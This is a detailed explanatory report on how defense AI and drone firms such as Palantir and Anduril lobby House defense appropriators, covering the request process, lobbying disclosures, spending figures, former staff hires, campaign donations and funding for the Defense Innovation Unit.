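# How Defense Technology Firms Lobby House Defense Appropriators on AI and Autonomy

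## The subcommittee, its bill and the lobbying disclosure rules

The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense writes the first House draft of the annual bill that funds most of the US military, including its artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense* page lists seventeen members, including the chair, Ken Calvert, a California Republican, and the senior Democrat, Betty McCollum. Their bill covers the armed services, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the defense agencies and intelligence activities. Other subcommittees handle military construction and nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). For fiscal 2026, Congress provided $839.2 billion through the defense bill, $8.4 billion more than the Pentagon had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department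 of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

Two groups of companies lobby on this bill. New entrants are younger firms, often backed by venture capital, that sell software, drones or autonomous systems. The best known are Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and Scale AI. Traditional primes, such as Lockheed Martin and RTX, are the long-established companies that hold the biggest weapons contracts.

AI and drone companies have reason to care about appropriators, the members and staff who provide money each year, because Congress can fund a product that the budget request left out. The Pentagon buys and develops technology through funding lines, the numbered entries in the defense budget tables that each pay for one program or activity. The President proposes an amount for each line in the annual budget request, and Congress can raise it, cut it or pay for something the President did not request. In *Backdoor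 Earmarks in the FY2026 Pentagon Budget* (2026), the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counted 1,090 congressional adds (increases above the request) to the procurement and research accounts for fiscal 2026, worth nearly $34 billion. For 822 of them, the Pentagon had requested no money for the project.

The House draft for fiscal 2027 funds three efforts that matter to the whole commercial-technology sector. They are the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys and adapts commercial technology; APFIT, a program that helps new products move from prototype to purchase; and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon organization for drones and autonomous weapons. Calvert named DIU and APFIT among his priorities in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026).

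### How a request travels

A company that makes software for flying drones in groups might want Congress to add $20 million to a Navy research line that could pay for it. Its lobbyists start with the office of a friendly member, often one with company jobs in the district, who need not sit on the Appropriations Committee. Many offices take requests through a web form. On the *Programmatic & Language Appropriations Requests* page, Rep. Diana DeGette's office invites organizations that take part in federally funded programs to ask for program money or for wording in a bill or report. Offices also set earlier deadlines than the committee does. Rep. Webster's *FY27 Appropriations Requests* (2026) page gave March 13, 2026 for defense, a week before the committee's cutoff.

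The member then submits either a program request, which asks for a stated amount for a program, or a language request, which asks for words in the bill or its accompanying committee report and generally carries no dollar figure. In a letter to colleagues about the fiscal 2024 bill, published by the House Appropriations Committee (2023), Calvert gave "$5.7 billion for F-35A aircraft" as an example of a program request. Members requesting research money had to pick the correct program element number, the code that identifies a research line, and Calvert told them not to guess. A company that provides the correct code, the amount and a draft paragraph saves the member's staff a good deal of work.

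For fiscal 2027, the portal opened on February 25, 2026 and closed to defense requests on March 20, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Guidance Overview* (2026). Under the committee's *Guidance for Programmatic and Language Requests*, each member uploads a signed letter and ranks every request by priority for each subcommittee, and may also rank a top ten across all subcommittees. The ranking probably matters as much to a lobbyist as the request itself, since a member can submit many requests but push hard for only a few.

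Almost none of this has to become public. Members enter requests in a database accessible only from the internal House network. The committee sets dates for members to post requests on their websites, but only for community project funding, the House's current name for earmarks. The defense subcommittee takes no earmark requests, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) also closed its defense bill to them for fiscal 2027. A member may choose to publish a request for drone money, but the committee's guidance does not require it.

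For-profit companies cannot receive House earmarks, which may go only to state, local or tribal governments and certain nonprofits (Office of Rep. Himes, 2026). But a congressional add is not an earmark under the rules, because it raises a program's funding without naming a recipient. The committee warns members, though, that a request for a non-federal entity may count as an earmark if nobody will compete for the money, or if the wording is so narrow that only one entity could apply.

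People disagree about how well that border holds. In the final fiscal 2026 agreement, Congress required the Pentagon to award added funds competitively or give them to programs that had previously won competitive awards. Taxpayers for Common Sense calls this "a distinction without a difference" because most existing programs meet the second condition and lawmakers often describe a project so specifically that one company is best placed to win. One of its examples is IonQ, a quantum computing company that had won contracts from adds in earlier years, before the adds disappeared from the fiscal 2025 tables. Part of that account comes from Wolfpack Research, an investor group that had bet against IonQ's stock and so stood to gain from bad news about the company. The count of adds is more reliable than the claim about their purpose, because anyone can check it against the published tables. Taxpayers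 for Common Sense accepts that Congress has the right to change the budget through adds, but wants sponsors to put their names to them.

After the deadline, the subcommittee's staff sort the requests and draft the mark, which is the amounts and text that the committee puts in its version of the bill. Meanwhile, the subcommittee holds hearings with military leaders. For fiscal 2026 it held six, plus seven classified sessions. The subcommittee then votes at a markup. For fiscal 2027, the committee released the bill on June 10, 2026, and the subcommittee met in closed session the next morning. The full committee, which may amend the subcommittee's work, approved the bill on June 24 by 34 votes to 27, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026).

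By that point the tables either include the company's $20 million or they don't, and an outsider usually cannot tell who asked for it. Floor amendments name their sponsors, but Taxpayers for Common Sense matched only 32 of the 1,090 fiscal 2026 additions to amendments on the House floor.

The Senate writes its own version and may need 60 votes to end debate on it. Negotiators, typically from the two defense subcommittees, then settle the differences and can drop funding that only one chamber added. They often finish late. The Pentagon has started 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a shutdown, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Fiscal 2027 was no exception. Heckman (2026) reported in *House defers potential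 shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* that the House had passed a measure that runs through December 11. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon cannot start new programs or raise production rates unless Congress grants an exception. That hurts a young company waiting for its first program more than a prime contractor with missiles already in production.

### What binds the Pentagon

Winning a place in the bill can mean several things, because Congress records its wishes in places that carry different force. Only the bill text becomes law, and it gives little detail. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) November draft for fiscal 2027 gives a single sum for each account, such as $56,052,343,000 for Army pay and related costs. A company's product rarely appears at that level. When bill text is more specific, it often forbids something.

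The funding tables in the committee report divide those sums among the lines, and the $20 million would appear there. House Report 119-162, the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), sets two rules for how the Pentagon must treat these amounts. First, the Pentagon may use each increase "only for the specific purposes indicated in the tables". Second, it must carry each congressional special interest item at the stated amount on DD Form 1414, the baseline against which it measures later transfers of money. An item qualifies as special interest if the tables show that the committee added to it or specifically cut it, or if a paragraph in the report uses the phrase "only for" or "only to".

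The phrase "only for" matters most when the committee does not increase funding. If the committee leaves a $40 million research line at the requested level, the program office has some freedom in how it spends the money. If the committee also specifies in its report that $10 million of it is "only for" drone-swarm software, it has reserved that part without increasing the total. A company could value such a sentence as highly as a funding increase.

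For an ordinary procurement or research line, the Pentagon can shift money in or out up to $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less, before it needs prior approval from the congressional defense committees. On a $40 million line, the limit is a cumulative $8 million over the year. But under the Pentagon's financial regulations, any change that affects a special interest item needs prior approval, whatever its size. The cover letters to the Pentagon's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) show that Section 8007 of the fiscal 2026 act required the baseline and that the Pentagon's acting comptroller sent it to Congress on March 4, 2026.

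Report language, the instructions and opinions in the committee report, is weaker still. In House Report 119-162 the committee "urges" the Navy to explore wider use of commercial supply chain management software that is sold at a firm fixed price, draws on real-time data and uses artificial intelligence. The Navy could do nothing in response. In the next paragraph the committee directs the Navy to report, within 90 days of enactment, on the systems it now uses and on a plan to adopt modern commercial software. It does not require the Navy to carry out that plan. Neither paragraph names a vendor or gives an amount.

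Agencies mostly follow such directions because they must ask the same committee for money the following year, but there are exceptions. Congress provided $453,828,000 in fiscal 2025 for the F/A-XX, the Navy's planned new fighter, and expected the Navy to award a development contract. The Navy had not done so by June 2025, and the committee could do little more than record its dismay, demand a report and recommend more than twice as much money for the next year.

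### Authorization and reconciliation

Companies that lobby on the defense appropriations bill nearly always lobby on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) too, which the armed services committees write. The NDAA sets policy and establishes or continues programs but provides no money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). If the NDAA authorizes an amount for a drone program but the appropriations bill provides nothing, the company has won a statement of policy but no funding.

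A third route, the reconciliation bill, has grown quickly. This is a separate budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations process. In July 2025 Congress used one to provide roughly $157 billion for defense. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested another $350 billion through reconciliation, and CSIS classified about $103 billion of it as next-generation technology and autonomy, which includes low-cost autonomous systems and AI. The budget resolutions before the House and Senate that summer allowed only $60 billion for defense in total.

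So much of the money that AI and drone companies most want was outside the control of Calvert's subcommittee. House appropriators had described the previous year's proposals as outside their jurisdiction. They can still fund the same programs in the regular bill. Senate appropriators did this in November 2026, moving into the regular bill nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* summary.

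### What a lobbying filing reveals

The public learns about this lobbying mainly from LDA filings, the quarterly reports that the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires and that the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect. According to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists is exempt from registering if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside lobbying firm is exempt if it earns no more than $3,500 from a client. Any company with a serious Washington office spends enough to have to register. The definition of a lobbyist leaves more undisclosed, because it broadly covers only someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive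 who flies in for a day of meetings with appropriators need not be named.

A filing by Anduril, a California maker of autonomous drones and weapons, is a good example of what firms disclose. For April through June 2026, Anduril (2026) reported $460,000 in lobbying expenses and named six lobbyists. One of them, Maggie Frankel, had worked for Senator Dave McCormick and for the Senate's homeland security committee. Under the defense heading, the company listed funding and policy for "unmanned and autonomous systems", along with rocket motors, command and control, space and other product areas. It named the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defense appropriations act, both versions of the NDAA and, under the budget heading, the 2025 reconciliation act. On defense, it contacted the House, the Senate, the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the White House budget office.

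The filing shows that Anduril lobbied the House on the bill in a quarter when the House was writing it, but not that anyone from Anduril spoke to the defense subcommittee. "House of Representatives" could mean Calvert's staff, the armed services committee or a member from Anduril's home district, and the company names no committee, member or aide. It also gives no amount sought and no position, so a company that wanted a budget line doubled could file the same text as one that wanted a rival's line cut. The $460,000 covers six issue areas, including homeland security and foreign relations, and the filing does not divide the total among them, so the share for defense appropriations could be most of it or a small part.

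Searches of these records can miss relevant lobbying. Anduril's filing never uses the words "artificial intelligence", and the company wrote "no bill numbers" beside the defense appropriations act, so a search for AI or for H.R. 9495, the House bill's number, would miss it. Relevant lobbying may also be split between two quarterly reports. Members' requests were due on March 20, so any lobbying to shape them belongs in the first-quarter report. The second-quarter report covers the weeks when staff drafted the mark and the committee voted.

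Filers calculate the dollar totals using the act and the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Under the act, they make a good-faith estimate and round anything above $5,000 to the nearest $10,000, so Anduril's figure represents between about $455,000 and $465,000. Anduril used the act's definition of lobbying. Companies may instead use the tax code's definitions, which also cover state lobbying and campaigns aimed at the general public, so some comparisons between firms are unreliable.

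Adding a company's lobbying report to those of its outside firms can produce a larger error, because it counts the firms' fees twice. A company that files for itself must estimate its total lobbying expenses, including what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $300,000 on its own staff and $160,000 on an outside firm. The company reports $460,000 and the firm reports $160,000, so adding the two gives $620,000, which overstates the spending by $160,000. For a company that files its own report, the safe total is the one in that report. Outside firms' income is the right measure only for a client that doesn't file its own.

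## What the firms have disclosed, 2018 to 2026

Anduril began by lobbying on homeland security as much as on defense. *Lobbying by Anduril Industries*, a page in ProPublica's database of lobbying disclosures, lists the bills that one outside team lobbied on for the company, starting with the fiscal 2018 spending package. They include homeland security bills for fiscal 2019, 2020 and 2021 and a border technology bill. The first stand-alone defense appropriations bill listed is for fiscal 2020. No lobbyist on the team reported a past job with an appropriations committee. Palantir, an older company, started earlier. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Palantir Technologies Inc* shows that outside lobbyists worked for it on the fiscal 2017 defense appropriations bill.

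### Spending

Reported totals cover all of a company's lobbying, including some unrelated to weapons. Palantir paid the lobbying firm Ballard Partners $300,000 to lobby on software at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Cornerstone Government Affairs (2026), another lobbying firm, reported $80,000 from Palantir for work on public health programs from April through June 2026.

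The table relies on companies' own reports, which should already include what they pay outside lobbying firms. Several figures come from Legis1, a legislative data service, and Congress.wiki, a site that compiles filings. The figures for RTX and Northrop Grumman, two traditional prime contractors, come from *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation*, a February 2025 investigation by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project. The investigation drew on disclosures but does not explain how it treated outside firms' fees, so the figures for these two companies are less certain.

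| Company | Period | Lobbying expenses | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX | Oct–Dec 2023 | $2.7 million | Tech Transparency Project |
| Northrop Grumman | Oct–Dec 2023 | $2.1 million | Tech Transparency Project |
| Palantir | Jul–Sep 2023 | $1.07 million | Palantir (2023) |
| Palantir | Oct–Dec 2023 | nearly $2.6 million | Tech Transparency Project |
| Palantir | All of 2024 | about $5.8 million | Tech Transparency Project |
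| Palantir | All of 2025 | about $6.0 million | Congress.wiki |
| Palantir | Apr–Jun 2025 | $1.64 million | Legis1 |
| Palantir | Jul–Sep 2025 | $1.23 million | Palantir (2025) |
| Palantir | Oct–Dec 2025 | $1.61 million | Legis1 |
| Palantir | Jan–Mar 2026 | $1.98 million | Legis1 |
| Palantir | Apr–Jun 2026 | $2.08 million | Legis1 |
| Scale AI | Apr–Jun 2025 | $230,000 | Legis1 |
| Anduril | Apr–Jun 2026 | $460,000 | Anduril |
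| Shield AI | Apr–Jun 2026 | $350,000 | Legis1 |

Legis1's numbers for Palantir look sound. Its figure for the third quarter of 2025 matches the one in Palantir's own filing, and its three quarterly figures for that year are consistent with the annual total.

Palantir spends far more on lobbying than the other new entrants. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent about four and a half times as much as Anduril and six times as much as Shield AI. Its spending rose only about 3 percent from 2024 to 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was 27 percent higher than in the same quarter a year earlier.

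Palantir outspent Northrop Grumman on lobbying in late 2023, as the Tech Transparency Project emphasized, but that quarter was unusual. Palantir had reported $1.07 million for the quarter before, and it averaged about $1.45 million a quarter in 2024, well below what either prime contractor spent in late 2023. Its spending settled at around $2 million a quarter only in 2026, which is close to what Northrop Grumman spent in late 2023.

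Some published totals are too high. The Revolving Door Project wrote that in 2025 Palantir spent over $3.3 million on outside firms and "another $6 million" on in-house lobbyists, which implies a total of more than $9 million. But if Palantir followed the disclosure rules, the $6 million already includes the outside fees, and more than half of its lobbying money went to outside firms. That would also explain why its filing for the third quarter of 2025 lists $1.23 million in expenses but only one lobbyist, Preston Feinberg.

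Scale AI's figures are also hard to reconcile. Legis1 reported that the company, which prepares data for AI systems, spent $3.15 million over four quarters and had 38 active lobbyists. Scale AI's own report for the second quarter of 2025 showed $230,000, a pace of less than $1 million a year. Spending may have more than tripled, or Legis1 may have added outside firms' income to the company's own total, so the table omits the $3.15 million figure.

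### Bills and programs

Palantir's filing for the third quarter of 2025 is fairly specific about programs but never uses the words "artificial intelligence." For H.R. 4016, the House's fiscal 2026 defense appropriations bill, it lists four subjects: Army intelligence and readiness, battlefield awareness, command and control in space, and data analysis for the Air Force. Palantir sells AI software for all four. The filing lists the same subjects for the Senate's bill, both versions of the defense authorization act and the 2025 reconciliation act. The repetition suggests that Palantir pursued the same programs through every bill that could fund or authorize them, though it may have just pasted the same text.

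Anduril describes types of product in its disclosures. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists autonomous systems first under H.R. 4016, and Anduril later gave nearly the same list for the fiscal 2027 bill. It also lobbied on autonomous systems in the energy and water bill, which other appropriators write, and on its surveillance towers in the homeland security bill. Anduril does not identify a drone or a funding line in any of these entries.

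Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a human pilot. According to Legis1, the company's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 discloses $350,000 in spending but lists no bills, issues or policy topics. The disclosure act requires companies that lobby to list the specific issues, so either Shield AI left them out or Legis1's data are incomplete. An earlier disclosure from the lobbying firm Miller Strategies gives a better idea of the company's interests. According to Congress.wiki, it covered procurement rules and export controls for autonomous defense systems, which are mostly matters for committees other than Appropriations.

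Scale AI's own report for the second quarter of 2025 mentions AI policy "as it relates to the Intelligence Community", according to Legis1. Its outside firms did more of the appropriations lobbying. One of them, SHW Partners, lobbied on budget and appropriations, defense, and science until Scale AI ended the contract in July 2026, Legis1 reported. Over five years the company and its firms reported lobbying on defense 60 times and on budget and appropriations nine times. The appropriations count probably understates their interest in the spending bill, because lobbyists often list it under defense.

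Established contractors also lobby on autonomy. Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* reproduces a report that lists "autonomous systems" among the programs in H.R. 4016, alongside resilient GPS and missile defense. The filer's name is missing, but the other products listed, including night vision, tactical radios, weather satellites and air traffic networks, fit L3Harris, another traditional prime. Autonomy was one of about ten items for the filer, which also lobbied on at least three other appropriations bills, including the one that funds NASA.

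### Former appropriations staff

Cornell Teague has the most direct connection to the defense subcommittee. According to his Alpine Group biography, he spent seven years on the House Appropriations Committee staff, the last three with the defense subcommittee, and joined the lobbying firm in 2017. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Palantir Technologies, Inc* lists him on a Palantir account whose registration covers "DOD Software Technology Procurement" and fiscal 2025 appropriations. Given the fiscal year, the registration probably dates from 2024, about seven years after he left the committee. Les Spivey, who once worked for Senate appropriators, is on the same account. According to Congress.wiki, Alpine reported $400,000 from Palantir in four filings through January 2026, though the work included air traffic control and other aviation issues.

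Teague knows how the subcommittee builds its bill. As a member of its staff, he oversaw the Pentagon's operations accounts, worth more than $250 billion a year. Those accounts pay for running the military, while the procurement and research accounts pay for drones and most new weapons. But the military can also pay for software with operations money, so his experience is more useful to Palantir than it would be to a drone maker.

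Anduril hired someone more senior, Will Smith, though he came from the full House Appropriations Committee, where he had been staff director. Cornerstone Government Affairs (2026) named him among eleven lobbyists and reported $60,000 from Anduril for January through March 2026, the quarter in which members' defense requests were due. The firm listed the fiscal 2026 and 2027 defense appropriations acts but no programs. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Anduril Industries Inc* lists Will Todd, who had worked for the Senate Appropriations Committee, on another Anduril account.

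Scale AI employed Alexander Hunt Davis, a former parliamentarian of the House Appropriations Committee, as an in-house lobbyist. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Palantir* lists two more former committee staff members, Steven Marchese and Karyn Richman, on a Palantir account. It is probably the Cornerstone account that dealt with public health in 2026, because some of their colleagues on it also lobbied for Anduril at Cornerstone. An appropriations background therefore doesn't prove that a lobbyist worked on the defense bill. Of these former House aides, only Teague lists a post with the defense subcommittee.

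Traditional prime contractors recruit from the same offices. Matt Washington, deputy to the House committee's Democratic staff director, left at the end of 2022 after 15 years and went to Boeing to handle its appropriations work, according to Roll Call's *DeLauro's Appropriations panel staff director heads downtown* (2023).

Lobbying firms advertise their lobbyists' appropriations experience. BP Pennington, a retired Navy captain at Cornerstone Government Affairs, used to run the office that represents the Navy and Marine Corps before the appropriations committees. He then led congressional relations at the drone maker AeroVironment, where, according to his Cornerstone biography, he "secured increased funding for 10 business units" in the fiscal 2025 and 2026 cycle. This claim is self-promotional and too broad to check against the funding tables.

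Palantir's newest lobbying hires come from parts of Congress other than House defense appropriations. In May 2026 it registered the firm Anchor & Arrow, two of whose four lobbyists had worked for the House Armed Services Committee or its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, according to Legis1. Legis1 also reported that in June Palantir added a firm represented by Mark Begich, a former senator from Alaska. Both registrations cover defense and name no bill.

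### The Tech Transparency Project's investigation

The Tech Transparency Project traced the careers of Palantir employees and lobbyists, examined disclosures and asked the people it named for comment. It found that Palantir had recruited from the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. Palantir's lobbying spending had grown from just over $1 million in 2016 to nearly $5.8 million in 2024, when the company also used more than half a dozen outside firms.

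The investigators found the most job moves between Palantir and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They listed three people who had moved from that office or related posts to Palantir, including Greg Little, one of the first officials to lead the office, who joined the company in August 2023. Three others had gone from Palantir to the Pentagon. Joseph Larson left Palantir's AI policy team in 2016 to become deputy chief of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program. He then worked at Anduril, returned to the Pentagon and rejoined Anduril in March 2024. One of the six, Will Thibeau, told the investigators that he had been a contractor at the office, not an employee. Palantir did not respond to their request for comment.

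Few of these people had worked for appropriators. One exception was William Duhnke, an outside lobbyist for Palantir who had been Republican staff director of the Senate Appropriations Committee. The investigation is better evidence about Palantir's access to the officials who choose and use its software than about its access to Calvert's subcommittee. The job histories can be checked, but the Tech Transparency Project is interpreting them when it calls them an "influence network" that Palantir built to secure government business. Companies also hire former officials for their knowledge of how the military works.

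The investigators also described a foundation that Palantir launched in 2023, which publishes a journal on technology and national security and held a forum on AI in warfare in May 2024. Such projects can make lawmakers more receptive to military AI, but little of their cost would count as lobbying under the disclosure act.

### Campaign donations

Anduril's executives give far more than its political action committee (PAC), which collects employees' donations and passes them to candidates. The PAC took in $22,684 in the first half of 2025, according to ProPublica's *Anduril Industries, Inc. Political Action Committee (Anduril Pac)*. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, counted $2.2 million in donations from the PAC, executives and other staff to 197 recipients in 2025 and early 2026.

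That money went to members of both parties on the defense subcommittee. McCollum and Tom Cole, who chairs the full committee, each received $15,000 for their campaigns. Ed Case received $12,500, Steve Womack $11,000, Pete Aguilar $10,000 and Calvert $8,000. Another $13,186 went to the Calvert Victory Fund. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, gave McCollum and Womack $7,000 each, the most one person may give a House candidate for a primary and a general election combined.

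Donations to those six campaigns come to $71,500, about 3 percent of the total. The Republican National Committee alone received $250,000. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Adam Smith and Mike Rogers, received $15,000 and $12,500, about as much each as the appropriators.

Many of the donations came in March 2026, when members were submitting their defense requests, and Luckey gave to both McCollum and Womack on March 17, three days before the deadline. The timing is weak evidence of a link to any request, because Anduril's executives also gave to dozens of other candidates that month, many with no role in appropriations, and had done much the same in March 2025. March is also the last month of a campaign finance quarter, when candidates press donors for money.

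Palantir's PAC is small too, but it concentrated more on appropriators. In September 2025 it gave $5,000 each to Calvert and Cole and $1,000 to Aguilar, according to Palantir's contribution report for the second half of the year. Those three donations made up just over half of the $21,000 the PAC gave in that period. In the first seven months of 2026 it gave $32,500 to candidates and committees, according to Employees of Palantir Technologies Inc. PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The July donations went to Senator Dan Sullivan's campaign and a PAC tied to Senator Roger Wicker. Palantir spent more than $4 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, so the PAC is a minor part of its political budget.

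Shaw (2026) reported in *DCCC Rakes in Millions From Palantir Lobbyists* that Palantir's outside lobbyists had raised millions for the House Democrats' campaign arm. These lobbyists have other clients, and the party committee spends the money on races across the country, so the fundraising is weak evidence about Palantir's dealings with appropriators.

### Venture investors

The new entrants' investors began lobbying later than the companies did. General Catalyst and Sequoia Capital first registered lobbyists in 2024, according to *Tech bros go to Washington* in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of military spending. After the November 2024 election, Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Anduril, hired three more firms, BGR Government Affairs, Cornerstone and Miller Strategies, to work on "issues related to AI" and other matters. That phrase could cover defense appropriations or the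 regulation of chatbots. A defense technology founder, whom the magazine did not name, described the lobbying as copying the "game" that Lockheed Martin and Boeing play.

Investors and companies often share lobbyists. Cornerstone has worked for Andreessen Horowitz, Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI. Miller Strategies has worked for Andreessen Horowitz, Shield AI and Palantir, which paid it $390,000 for work that included defense appropriations, according to the Revolving Door Project. A Cornerstone lobbyist who visits an appropriator's office could represent any of its four clients listed here, and the filings would not show which.

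## The campaign for commercial-technology funding, 2021 to 2025

The new entrants' main complaint to Congress is delay. A company can build a drone or a piece of software, test it successfully with a military unit and then wait years for a funding line that lets the military buy it in quantity. The Pentagon plans its budget roughly two years ahead, so it has no money set aside for a product that nobody foresaw. A startup may run out of cash during this gap between prototype and purchase, which people in the industry call the "valley of death".

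Budget categories add to the delay. Congress funds research, procurement and operations separately, and the Pentagon generally cannot spend money from one category, or "color", on another. Software fits this system badly because its makers keep developing it while the military uses it. The proposed remedies were larger funds not tied to named programs, money not restricted to one color, and fixed-price purchases of finished commercial products.

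### Palantir's case

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, argued for all of these before the House Armed Services Committee in September 2024 (*Statement by Shyam Sankar*). Much of what he asked for would also have needed the appropriators' agreement. He wanted Congress to pay for more military users of Maven Smart System, the AI platform behind the Pentagon's Maven program, for which Palantir holds the contract. He also wanted the combatant commands, which run military operations, to have their own money for buying technology. He suggested 5 percent of the budget, which would be about $42 billion of the fiscal 2026 defense act. And he recommended a Pentagon budget reform commission's proposals on the colors of money and the limits on moving funds between budget lines.

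Sankar argued that program offices too often build their own software because they fear dependence on one vendor, think every military need is unique or balk at the initial price of a license. He called this wasteful and often illegal, since the law requires the Pentagon to prefer commercial products. He also attacked cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a company's costs and adds a fee. A commercial software firm spends its investors' money on development before it has a customer, and a price based on the costs of one contract doesn't repay that investment. He acknowledged that procurement offices like cost-plus contracts because they limit contractors' margins. With a fixed price, the government gives up that limit in return for protection against overruns.

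Palantir stood to gain from nearly every item on the list. The argument could still be right, but part of Sankar's testimony weakens the case for new funds. He said that Palantir could not have stayed in business without existing procedures for urgent battlefield needs, and that officials should use such procedures far more often. If he is right, some of the delay comes from officials not using the powers they already have, which more flexible money would not fix.

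Doug Beck, then DIU's director, wanted a similar change. According to Defense One's *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?*, he said in December 2024 that the Pentagon should signal steady demand in areas such as AI and autonomy instead of specifying programs. The article said this could help companies like Anduril, which develops products before the Pentagon asks for them. Beck hoped it would also make companies compete. Within about a week, however, Palantir had announced partnerships with Anduril and Shield AI, whose products partly compete.

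### Calvert's plan for DIU

Calvert had backed commercial-technology funding well before Sankar testified. He championed creating APFIT in the 2022 defense authorization act, according to DefenseScoop's *HAC-D chair wants to give new DIU director more flexibility*. In June 2023, in his first year writing the defense appropriations bill as chair, he proposed something much larger.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) recommended $1,033,064,000 for a "hedge portfolio" of many cheap systems that the military could field within one to three years. Examples included drones, satellites, munitions, communications equipment and AI agents. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) would spend the money, and each military service would name a lead office for working with unconventional companies and investors. The committee also recommended $220 million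 for DIU to help combatant commands adopt the new systems quickly.

The committee wanted a hedge because it saw growing tactical and logistical risks to existing weapons and thought the defense industry lacked capacity and diversity. It had watched unconventional weapons from unconventional suppliers succeed in Ukraine. It also expected private investors to pay part of the cost. Calvert stressed price at a defense forum in California, according to DefenseScoop, and cited SpaceX, whose arrival had made satellite launches much cheaper.

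Almost $650 million of the DIU money would go into budget activity eight, a pilot category for software that the committee proposed to widen. DIU could then use the same money for research, production or operations. "It has no color attached to it," Calvert told DefenseScoop, and Beck could spend it on "just about anything he wants". In exchange for letting DIU choose more of the spending itself, the committee demanded a spending plan with ten candidate projects within 90 days, and quarterly reports on each project's costs, risks and milestones.

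As far as published accounts show, the idea came from inside the Pentagon. C4ISRNET's *House panel eyes billion dollar Pentagon fund to push commercial tech* (2023) credits Mike Brown, a former DIU director. Thomas (2023), in *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*, also names Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, who had recently retired as chief of naval research. The House Appropriations Committee thanked the Pentagon, "industry," think tanks and others for their input on the bill, but named no company. New entrants may have helped shape the plan or only welcomed it.

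Senate appropriators were reluctant to start large new innovation programs. Thomas reported that they wrote that the Pentagon already had "ample authorities" for flexible buying, but they did not respond directly to the House plan. Their bill put more than $1.2 billion into existing funds for moving prototypes toward production, and they described two small-business research programs, worth another $2 billion a year, as underused. They worried that faster buying would bypass controls that prevent waste and cost growth. They also thought that giving purchasing power to many innovation offices would weaken the officials who normally run acquisitions.

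The final fiscal 2024 law gave Calvert most of the money but less of the structure he had sought. DIU received $983 million, about 95 percent of the House figure, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit would get major funding boost in spending bill* (2024). Negotiators replaced the hedge portfolio language and dropped the House's requirement for a lead office. Instead, each service had to identify an organization with "proven competence in partnering with commercial entities". The law kept budget activity eight, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary. But the money was less open-ended than Calvert had described. Defense Daily's *Congressional Appropriators Bet Big On DIU In FY ’24 Appropriations Bill* reported that the total included $589.4 million for fielding technology, none of which the Pentagon had requested, and that Congress had listed more than a dozen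 categories for that money.

### DIU and APFIT year by year

News outlets and committees count DIU's money differently because it sits in several accounts. For fiscal 2023, Thomas gives $112 million, excluding a network that DIU oversees, while C4ISRNET gives $191 million across several accounts. For the final fiscal 2024 law, MeriTalk counted $946 million rather than $983 million. The House figures for fiscal 2025 and 2026 also include other innovation programs, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

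| Fiscal year and stage | Amount | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, final | $43 million | Thomas |
| 2023, final | $112 million or $191 million | Thomas; C4ISRNET |
| 2024, request | about $120 million | Thomas |
| 2024, House | $1.03 billion | House Appropriations Committee |
| 2024, final | $983 million | C4ISRNET |
| 2025, House | over $1.3 billion, with other innovation efforts | Calvert |
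| 2026, request | $48.4 million (research lines) | House Appropriations Committee |
| 2026, House | $1.3 billion, with APFIT and the Office of Strategic Capital | Congressional Record |
| 2026, final | $429.5 million (research lines) | House Appropriations Committee |

At the fiscal 2025 markup, Calvert told colleagues that the country could not fix its defense industry by relying on "large-dollar, capital intensive, high-stakes programs". But Congress never finished that year's regular defense bill and funded the Pentagon through a full-year continuing act instead.

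APFIT is smaller. The House bill for fiscal 2024 included $300 million for it, Calvert said on the House floor (Congressional Record, 2023). For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested no money for APFIT's research line, and Congress added $75 million. The program's total may be higher because procurement accounts can also fund it.

The House Appropriations Committee's summary of the fiscal 2026 law, Public Law 119-75, calls the investments in DIU and APFIT "elevated". They were well above the request, but DIU's research lines in the regular act totaled less than half of the $983 million it had received two years earlier.

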